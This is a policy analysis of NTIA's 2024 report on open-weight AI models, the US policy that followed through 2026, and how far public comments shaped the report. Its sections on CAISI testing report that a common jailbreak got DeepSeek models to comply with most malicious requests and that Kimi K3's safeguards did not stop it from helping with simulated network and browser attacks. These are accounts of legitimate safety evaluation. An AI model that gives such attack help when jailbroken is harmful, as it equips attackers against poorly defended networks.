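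Suppose testers find that someone with a specialised master's degree could use a language model to make a certain weapon, with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The government should then consider restricting either that class of model or the materials, though the agency in charge may still recommend neither.

If the government only required suppliers to track purchases of materials, the case would move down one row in the table, where the same two measures would still be listed. If it licensed both buyers and sellers, the case would move to the bottom row and need no further action. But if a later model could guide a hobbyist through the same work, the only measures in the bottom row would be restrictions on models. Controlling materials can therefore delay a decision about models without removing the need for one.

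The table leaves out how many people the weapon could kill and how likely an attempt is to succeed. A doctoral chemist making a crude poison and one making a nerve agent would fall in the same column. It also doesn't compare open models with closed ones, so it cannot show that open weights caused the added danger. NTIA presented the table as an illustration of the process and left real tables to subject experts.

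### What the plan left open

President Biden's order had given the Commerce Department 270 days to produce the report. In it, NTIA set no actual threshold and no deadline for carrying out the recommendations. It also gave no budget for the programme and did not name an agency to run it. The recommendations mostly concern what "the federal government" should do.

Some of this is understandable, since NTIA is an advisory agency and cannot assign money or command other departments, but it could have suggested who should act first. The omission matters because NTIA admits in the report that the government lacked the capacity to track many of the risks or deal with them effectively. Congress made up to $10 million available that year to the US AI Safety Institute, the obvious candidate for much of the testing, which was about a tenth of what GPT-4 had cost to train.

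A policy of waiting for evidence depends on how well that evidence is collected, so someone who accepted every argument in the report could still reasonably have wanted a temporary limit on the most capable releases until the government had the staff to do the monitoring. NTIA's main reply was that a prohibition would itself cut off evidence.

### Reactions in 2024

Supporters of open models, including the Open Technology Institute and Public Knowledge, welcomed the report. The Associated Press emphasized the word "now" more, reporting that the White House saw no need for restrictions, at least for the time being.

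In the summer of 2024, many AI safety groups backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have set binding rules for models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. Many supporters of open models opposed the bill because they feared it would deter companies from publishing weights. The legislature passed it in August.

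Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules informed by an empirical study of where AI was heading. Both points resemble NTIA's. After the veto, California and the federal government both favoured basing policy on evidence, but neither had a law requiring developers to supply it.

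The federal government filled some of the gaps before Biden left office. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before and after release. In October a presidential memorandum on national security made the institute the main contact for voluntary testing and gave other agencies the classified work on hacking and nuclear risks. These steps named agencies and set dates, which the report had not done. But they relied on companies' cooperation and dealt mainly with leading models in general rather than open-weight models specifically.

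### The end of Order 14110 and the export rule

Order 14110 had also used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to report on the training of their largest models and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would have required these reports regularly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the clearest legal basis for the mandatory part of NTIA's first step, along with the official definition of a dual-use foundation model.

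A week before the revocation, BIS had issued its first export controls on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger rule on advanced chips. The controls covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, as two LessWrong posts, *The open weight paradox* and *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls*, point out. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have narrowed the controls.

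The exemption agreed with NTIA's advice, but it had the odd result that a company might need a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign customer but not to post them for the whole world. The rule made more sense as a defence against the theft or quiet transfer of secret models, whose owners had commercial reasons not to publish them, though it did not restrict owners who wanted to publish.

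The controls on weights had little practical effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the effective date. The new rule concerns chips and servers, including Chinese companies' remote use of them through data centres in other countries, according to BIS (2026) and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

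### The tests at CAISI

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a stronger focus on competition with other countries. CAISI continued to test models, and its published work on Chinese open models is the closest thing to the monitoring that NTIA recommended.

The first large evaluation, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models. CAISI found that they trailed American models, especially in software engineering and hacking. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

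In May 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, though DeepSeek had described it as roughly level with recent ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI saw the gap widening, while an independent index showed it staying about the same, and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's job includes promoting American AI, which gives it some reason to rate Chinese models poorly. But it also reported a result in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable OpenAI model in five of seven tests.

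CAISI measures this as a gap between countries. For most purposes it is also a gap between open and closed models, because the leading Chinese models have been open and the leading American ones closed. If an American company released the weights of a model as strong as its best closed one, CAISI's measure would no longer be a good estimate of how much time policymakers have to act.

The most alarming result came two months later. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents joint tests of Moonshot's open model by the American and British institutes. One test used 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measured how far a model got towards a working attack. The other was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that the British institute had used before. The Decoder gives the scores:

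| Measure | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited to the highest level | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with either kind of attack. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the comparison, so those scores reflect the models' abilities rather than what the companies let the public do with them. The simulation also had no active defenders. The institutes still concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it initial access and told it to attack.

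### From permission to promotion

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration went further towards openness than NTIA had. It left the decision to publish weights to developers, but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models, which it hoped would become standards for businesses and researchers around the world. It also backed NAIRR and asked NTIA, which had recommended monitoring open models, to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

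The plan retained monitoring, directing CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks and to study Chinese models. It also called for stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA, the kind of control on materials that NTIA had suggested. But it dropped the idea that monitoring results might lead to limits on open weights.

This support has continued. In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a White House official describes "strong support" for open-weight models as the administration's long-standing policy. But in August 2026, the White House left such models off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

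### The testing framework of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding flaws in software. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that brought back something like NTIA's thresholds. It called for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and let the director of the National Security Agency designate models above a certain level as "covered frontier models". The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the order cannot be used as authority for mandatory licensing.

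Companies could volunteer to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The limit was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. The president's adviser David Sacks said the order was meant only for models that represent a large step forward in hacking, such as Mythos.

At a meeting on 4 August, the White House told companies that the programme would not cover open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described the exemption in general terms. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) referred to models from American companies, while *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times) focused on Chinese ones. The exemption probably covers both, but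 outsiders cannot check because the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

There is a reasonable defence of it. Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for US government tests. If closed models keep reaching new abilities first, testing them also gives warning about open models, as NTIA had proposed. And CAISI can test a Chinese model after its release without anyone's permission.

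But the exemption removes the test when it would be most useful, because publication is irreversible and a month's delay does an open developer little harm. It also goes against NTIA's advice to set criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights are published. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published in Tech Policy Press, accepts that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that this is no reason to excuse them from the duty to reduce risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, which would also burden his competitors that release open models.

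### Restrictions after all, on closed models

Ten days after the June order, a Commerce Department directive required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for all its customers.

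The June order did not prevent this, because it only ruled out using the order itself as authority for licensing. The department relied on export control, the kind of law NTIA had suggested for restricting weights. But the directive worked so quickly because the models were closed and Anthropic could turn them off. The developer of an open model cannot do this, and American export regulations generally do not cover technology that is already public. Officials would have to act before an open model's release to restrict it this way.

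Officials have also considered measures against Chinese open models, for reasons other than the weapons risks in the sample table. Many officials accuse Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions.

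Congress has been looking at dependence on China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners found in a report dated 20 November 2026 that Chinese open models were already in wide use across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. The chairmen compared the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. The difficulty of tracking use also affects NTIA's plan, since adoption was one of the plan's ten factors and the government apparently lacks good figures for it.

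The committees' recommendations include building an American alternative and finding out which models organisations are running. BSA had asked NTIA in 2024 to hold off on specific policies. Two years later, on 2 December, Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that BSA wanted Congress to preserve access to these models, partly because they lower costs.

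### The parts of the plan that exist

By early December 2026 the government had built some of what NTIA recommended, though no agency ran it as a single programme:

| Part of the plan | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government testing | Exists at CAISI, which depends on companies' cooperation for access to closed models before release |
| Mandatory audits or reports | No general federal requirement; the reporting duties ended with Order 14110 |
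| Tests before developers publish weights | Not required; the voluntary programme reportedly exempts open models |
| Measurement of the policymaking runway | Partial, through CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models |
| Risk indicators with thresholds | Ordered for hacking, in classified form; no published set for the other risks |
| Legal power to restrict access | Used on closed models through export law; untried on open weights |
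| Support for open models | Stated policy since July 2025 |

Without a public threshold, it is hard to know how to respond to a result like Kimi K3's. The indicator exists, since the institutes can count how often a model completes the simulated attack. If the government had decided beforehand that a single complete attack by an open model called for a response, it would have had to consider one in July 2026. If it had set the threshold at half of all attempts, it could have waited. Without either rule, an official can cite the same test to show that Chinese models are far behind or that anyone can now download a model able to break into a small company.

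Limits on weights would have helped little in that case, because Moonshot is a Chinese company. The remaining responses make potential targets harder to attack. The June order provides for one of these, a clearinghouse under the Treasury where companies and agencies can voluntarily share the work of finding and fixing software flaws.

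## How far the comments shaped the recommendation

NTIA wrote that it based its report and findings "in large part" on public feedback. The same sentence appears in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), the web edition of the executive summary. This feedback includes the 332 comments and input from two public events and other outreach.

The comments shaped the recommendation in the sense that staff took many facts and examples from them, and the endnotes are good evidence of this. The claim that different comments would have led to a different recommendation is harder to support, and the endnotes are poor evidence for it.

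### Where the citations fall

By an unofficial count, about a quarter of the endnotes in NTIA's report (73 of 286) cite at least one comment. Most of the others cite research papers, news stories or government documents.

NTIA's report cites the comments in 27 of its 54 endnotes on competition, innovation and research, but in only 5 of the 49 on public safety, the topic that matters most to the case for restrictions. In the policy chapter, it cites them in 16 of the 34 endnotes on the three options and in only 2 of the 26 on the recommendations.

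The table below counts one citation each time NTIA cites a commenter in an endnote, however many sentences it quotes there. The comment that Withers wrote for CNAS counts as one document, so the total is 51 commenters.

| Group | Commenters | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society and public policy groups | 9 | 35 |
| Open-source and open-research organisations | 5 | 24 |
| Developers of large models | 7 | 20 |
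| Safety and security groups | 7 | 20 |
| Trade associations and sector coalitions | 11 | 15 |
| Academics | 3 | 13 |
| Other companies and investors | 6 | 11 |
| Individuals | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 51 | 143 |

Companies and trade associations make up nearly half of the commenters but receive less than a third of the citations. CDT receives the most, with 12, almost as many as all 11 trade associations combined. RAND has nine and Hugging Face has eight. Citation counts don't reliably measure influence, however. CDT's comment was also one of the longest and best documented, which gave staff more to cite.

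The 20 citations of safety and security groups overstate the weight NTIA gave to their concerns. RAND and the Johns Hopkins center account for 14 of them, and NTIA often cites RAND on benefits, such as more competition and the discovery of flaws. NTIA cites the Center for AI Policy once, for its estimate of how far open models trail closed ones, and the Future of Life Institute once, on openness as a spectrum.

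The count also includes some repetition. NTIA quotes the same RAND sentence about APIs in two endnotes, and another RAND sentence, about competition, in two more. The paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which was not a comment, appears in 15 endnotes, more than any commenter.

### What NTIA did with the arguments

When the agency cites a comment, it may have built its analysis on the comment or only noticed it. The examples below distinguish the two cases.

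| Use | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adopted as the framework | Marginal risk, which Bommasani and his co-signatories asked NTIA to consider |
| Accepted as fact | Thorn on current misuse of image generators; Johns Hopkins on the fine-tuning of Evo; CSET on academic laboratories that cannot afford to run an API |
| Listed without endorsement | The First Amendment argument from CDT, the Abundance Institute, Mozilla and Hans; Barrett's staged release |
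| Left out | The Center for AI Policy's proposed limits on high-risk models; Google's presumption against releasing some future weights; OpenAI's assessments for the most expensive models; Microsoft's possible licence for models with weapons-related abilities; Withers's threshold based on Chinese models |

Of the ideas in the comments, marginal risk is the most likely to have changed the report, because NTIA organised its whole analysis around it. But the academics had published the idea before the inquiry opened, and NTIA asked about comparative risk in its own notice. The comments probably did not introduce staff to the approach, but they showed the agency that many groups would accept it.

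The comments may have persuaded NTIA to take the First Amendment question seriously, but they did not persuade it to accept their answer. NTIA cites four comments and then an opposing essay by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, which Lawfare published on 4 April 2024, a week after the comment period closed. In another endnote, the agency gives its own view that a restriction based on non-expressive activity, such as a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control, would face fewer legal challenges.

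NTIA cites Google, OpenAI and Microsoft but omits the condition each company described under which a future model might need special treatment. It quotes Google, for instance, on research into bias and on the danger of deepfakes. NTIA did consider similar policies, since its general list of possible restrictions includes licensing and staged release, but readers of the report would not learn that some of the leading developers had proposed them.

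If the report omits a proposal, staff may still have discussed it at length and decided it was too detailed for a report that set no thresholds.

### The sources of the monitoring plan

NTIA cites only two comments in its recommendations, both on side issues. It cites RAND on APIs as the usual form of structured access, and CDT on the First Amendment. It cites no comment for the portfolio of risks, the indicators or the thresholds.

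In its earlier discussion of monitoring as an option, NTIA cites comments on practical details: Google on standard tests, IBM on cooperation between agencies and with other countries, and the AI Policy and Governance Working Group on storing research securely. But for monitoring's main advantage, that it gives the government time to build staff and knowledge, NTIA cites its own March 2024 report on AI accountability. It relies on that report again when it recommends independent audits.

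The accountability report drew on more than 1,400 comments from an earlier consultation, so the public had some indirect part in this reasoning, though those commenters had answered different questions.

Much of the plan can also be traced to the February notice, in which the agency had already asked how long open models take to catch up, which metrics and thresholds might guide decisions, and how to plan while the technology kept changing. The agency later turned these questions into tasks for the government by recommending that it measure the policymaking runway and set thresholds. Commenters disagreed about the answers, so they are unlikely to have determined the tasks.

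However, two comments could have influenced the plan without receiving credit for it. Johns Hopkins told NTIA that it was not suggesting export controls "today" but that the government should prepare them in case they became relevant. This quotation is closer to the final recommendation than any other in the endnotes, but NTIA cites it for a sentence about how uncertain the harms and benefits of any particular use are, not for the recommendation. CDT had asked for continuous monitoring, and NTIA does not cite it on that point.

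### What a citation cannot show

Readers can't tell from an endnote alone whether the cited comment influenced the report. Staff may have changed their minds after reading it, or they may have written the sentence first and then searched the docket for someone who agreed. NTIA introduces many comments with "See, e.g.", the legal signal for an example, which is consistent with either practice.

Several mistakes suggest that the endnotes are not a careful record of how the report developed. NTIA used a quotation from Barrett to support nearly the opposite of his point, and credited the AI Policy and Governance Working Group with words from another comment. Near the end, seven endnotes in a row also appear to sit one place too early. For example, a source on video generators follows a sentence about Evo instead of a later sentence about image and video generators. None of the seven cites a comment,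 so they do not affect the count, but they show that someone changed the text or the notes late and did not check that they still matched.

Citations can also understate influence. The roughly 280 comments that NTIA does not cite may have influenced staff by their number alone, if most of them took the same position. NTIA published no tally of positions, so readers cannot tell from the report whether the recommendation followed the majority.

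### Davidson and the agency's earlier views

Alan Davidson led NTIA throughout the inquiry and had long experience with this kind of dispute. Early in his career he worked on encryption policy at CDT. He later started Google's public policy office in Washington, directed OTI and served as a vice-president of Mozilla. All four organisations sent comments, which together account for 26 of the 143 citations.

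That is weak evidence of favouritism. People who work on technology policy often move between these organisations, and Google went further than the other large companies in saying that some weights should stay private. But given his career, Davidson probably knew the case for openness well before he received any comments on model weights.

His public statements before the deadline were balanced. In December 2023 he opened NTIA's public discussion of the subject at a CDT event. When the agency announced its request for comment in February, he described open models as both a way to spread powerful tools and a source of safety problems. He did not commit NTIA to a result on either occasion. The notice leaned slightly towards openness, and staff wrote it before receiving any comments.

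Around the time of the report's release, Davidson told the Associated Press that a strong narrative about risk had prevailed a year earlier, and that the report took a more balanced view. This suggests that opinion had shifted, at least as he saw it. The comments may have contributed to the shift, as may the research by Kapoor and colleagues that staff often cited, or the fact that developers had released many open models over the year without an obvious disaster.

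NTIA also says that the government has tended to leave new technologies to the market. It cites the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for electronic commerce, which encouraged industry to regulate itself where appropriate. An agency with this history would need strong evidence before it recommended that developers get permission before publishing model weights.

The public events are hard to assess. NTIA says only that they gathered views from a range of policy and technology experts. It gives no dates or speakers and does not say what it learned, and no endnote cites anything said at either event. The CDT event was probably one of the two.

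### Advice from other agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks and critical infrastructure, responded in May 2024. It distinguished harms that the people running a model do not want, such as a security flaw in a power company's system, from other harms. It thought developers could reduce the unwanted harms by building in protections from the start.

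NTIA adopted this distinction in its main text and concluded that unwanted harms are easier to prevent than deliberate ones. It quoted the same passage from CISA in two consecutive endnotes. In that passage, CISA expected open models from responsible developers to be generally safer and harder to misuse than models closed to public audit.

That last judgement goes further than the distinction supports. An audit can find a flaw that the developer wants to fix, but it does not stop a criminal from fine-tuning a copy. Even so, CISA's position could have mattered more than dozens of similar comments, because NTIA had to expect objections from security agencies and CISA, one of those agencies, had taken a favourable view of open models. This is an inference from CISA's role, since NTIA does not say how much weight it gave the response.

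The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, was also sympathetic. On 10 July 2024 its technology staff published a post arguing that the history of open-source software shows the value that open-weight models could bring, through innovation, competition, wider choice and lower costs. NTIA quotes this post in its main text but quotes no comments there. OpenAI is the only commenter that the main text names for something in a comment, which it paraphrases.

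The FTC quotation also shows that NTIA was still adding to the report less than three weeks before publication. The quoted post supports a point about competition that commenters had already made, so it does not show that the FTC changed the recommendation. The comments may even have influenced the FTC, since CDT, Mozilla and their co-signatories had sent its chair a copy of their joint letter in March.

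### The State Department

President Biden's order required the Commerce Department to consult the State Department and the heads of other relevant agencies. NTIA published no account of their advice. The only State Department document in its endnotes is a public one from 2023 on disinformation aimed at women.

The department's influence is most likely to appear in the section on geopolitical benefits. NTIA argues there that open American models could strengthen alliances, spread democratic values and help the United States set global norms for AI. It names South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that actively support open models. The section's only endnote cites RAND and the Connected Health Initiative on international coordination, and the rest of the section has no stated source.

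Diplomats would have had views on these subjects, and the list of partners resembles one a foreign ministry might write. But NTIA staff could have written it themselves, or borrowed from Meta, which had told NTIA that the world might come to build on models that did not reflect American values. NTIA does not cite Meta in this section, so the similarity is not enough to show that it borrowed from Meta.

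If the State Department did supply this material, the comments shaped the report less than NTIA suggests, because the benefit to American influence was one of the main arguments against restrictions. But the department might just as well have warned about China's use of American weights, which NTIA discusses at greater length and with more sources than it does that benefit.

### SB 1047 and Llama 3.1

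California's SB 1047 also prompted public debate about open weights during the same months. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, shortly before NTIA's notice, and the state senate passed it in May. Meta and a16z, which both commented in NTIA's inquiry, opposed the bill. Agency staff could therefore have come across many of the docket's arguments in the press or in meetings about the bill.

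NTIA's report does not mention SB 1047. A federal agency may prefer to stay out of a state legislature's business, so we can infer little from the omission. The dispute over the bill makes it harder to credit the comments with any argument that was also circulating elsewhere, but there is no sign that the dispute altered the recommendation.

The timing of Meta's Llama 3.1 release looks more suspicious at first. On 23 July 2024, a week before NTIA published its report, Meta released the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model, along with an essay by Zuckerberg praising open models. A report opposing such releases would have been awkward then.

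A more ordinary explanation for the dates is that President Biden's 270-day deadline for the report fell on 26 July. The latest dated source in NTIA's endnotes is the FTC post of 10 July, and the agency discusses Llama 3, which Meta released in April, but not Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 almost certainly came too late to affect the analysis. Officials could still have considered it when deciding how to present the report, and Meta could have told them about the release in advance, but no public evidence shows either.

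### The records that would settle it

When a US federal agency makes a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its decision. The agency must answer significant comments, and a court can strike down the rule if it does not. Anyone can compare the proposal with the final rule and read the agency's reasons for the changes.

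NTIA was writing advice to the president, so it had no such duty. It published no draft of the report. The closest thing to one was the February notice, which contained questions but no proposed policy. Commenters could not object to the monitoring plan because they had not seen it.

The most useful missing record would be an outline or draft from before 27 March 2024. If staff had already chosen monitoring by then, the comments could have added support and detail but not the basic idea. If early drafts favoured restrictions, or left the choice open until staff had read the docket, NTIA's claim would look much stronger. Staff summaries of the comments would show whether anyone counted positions or singled out particular filings.

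Edits from the State Department and other agencies would help separate their influence from the public's, as would a log of NTIA's meetings with companies and advocacy groups. The Open Source Initiative described a listening session that NTIA held with non-profits in February 2024, but one participant's account cannot show whom else the agency met or what staff concluded.

None of the internal documents appears to be public. Anyone may request them under the Freedom of Information Act, but an exemption lets agencies withhold drafts and internal advice until they are 25 years old. A list of meetings would be harder to withhold, since the exemption mainly protects opinions and recommendations. Interviews with Davidson and the staff who wrote the report could provide some of the missing information sooner, especially about what they had planned to recommend before the comments arrived.
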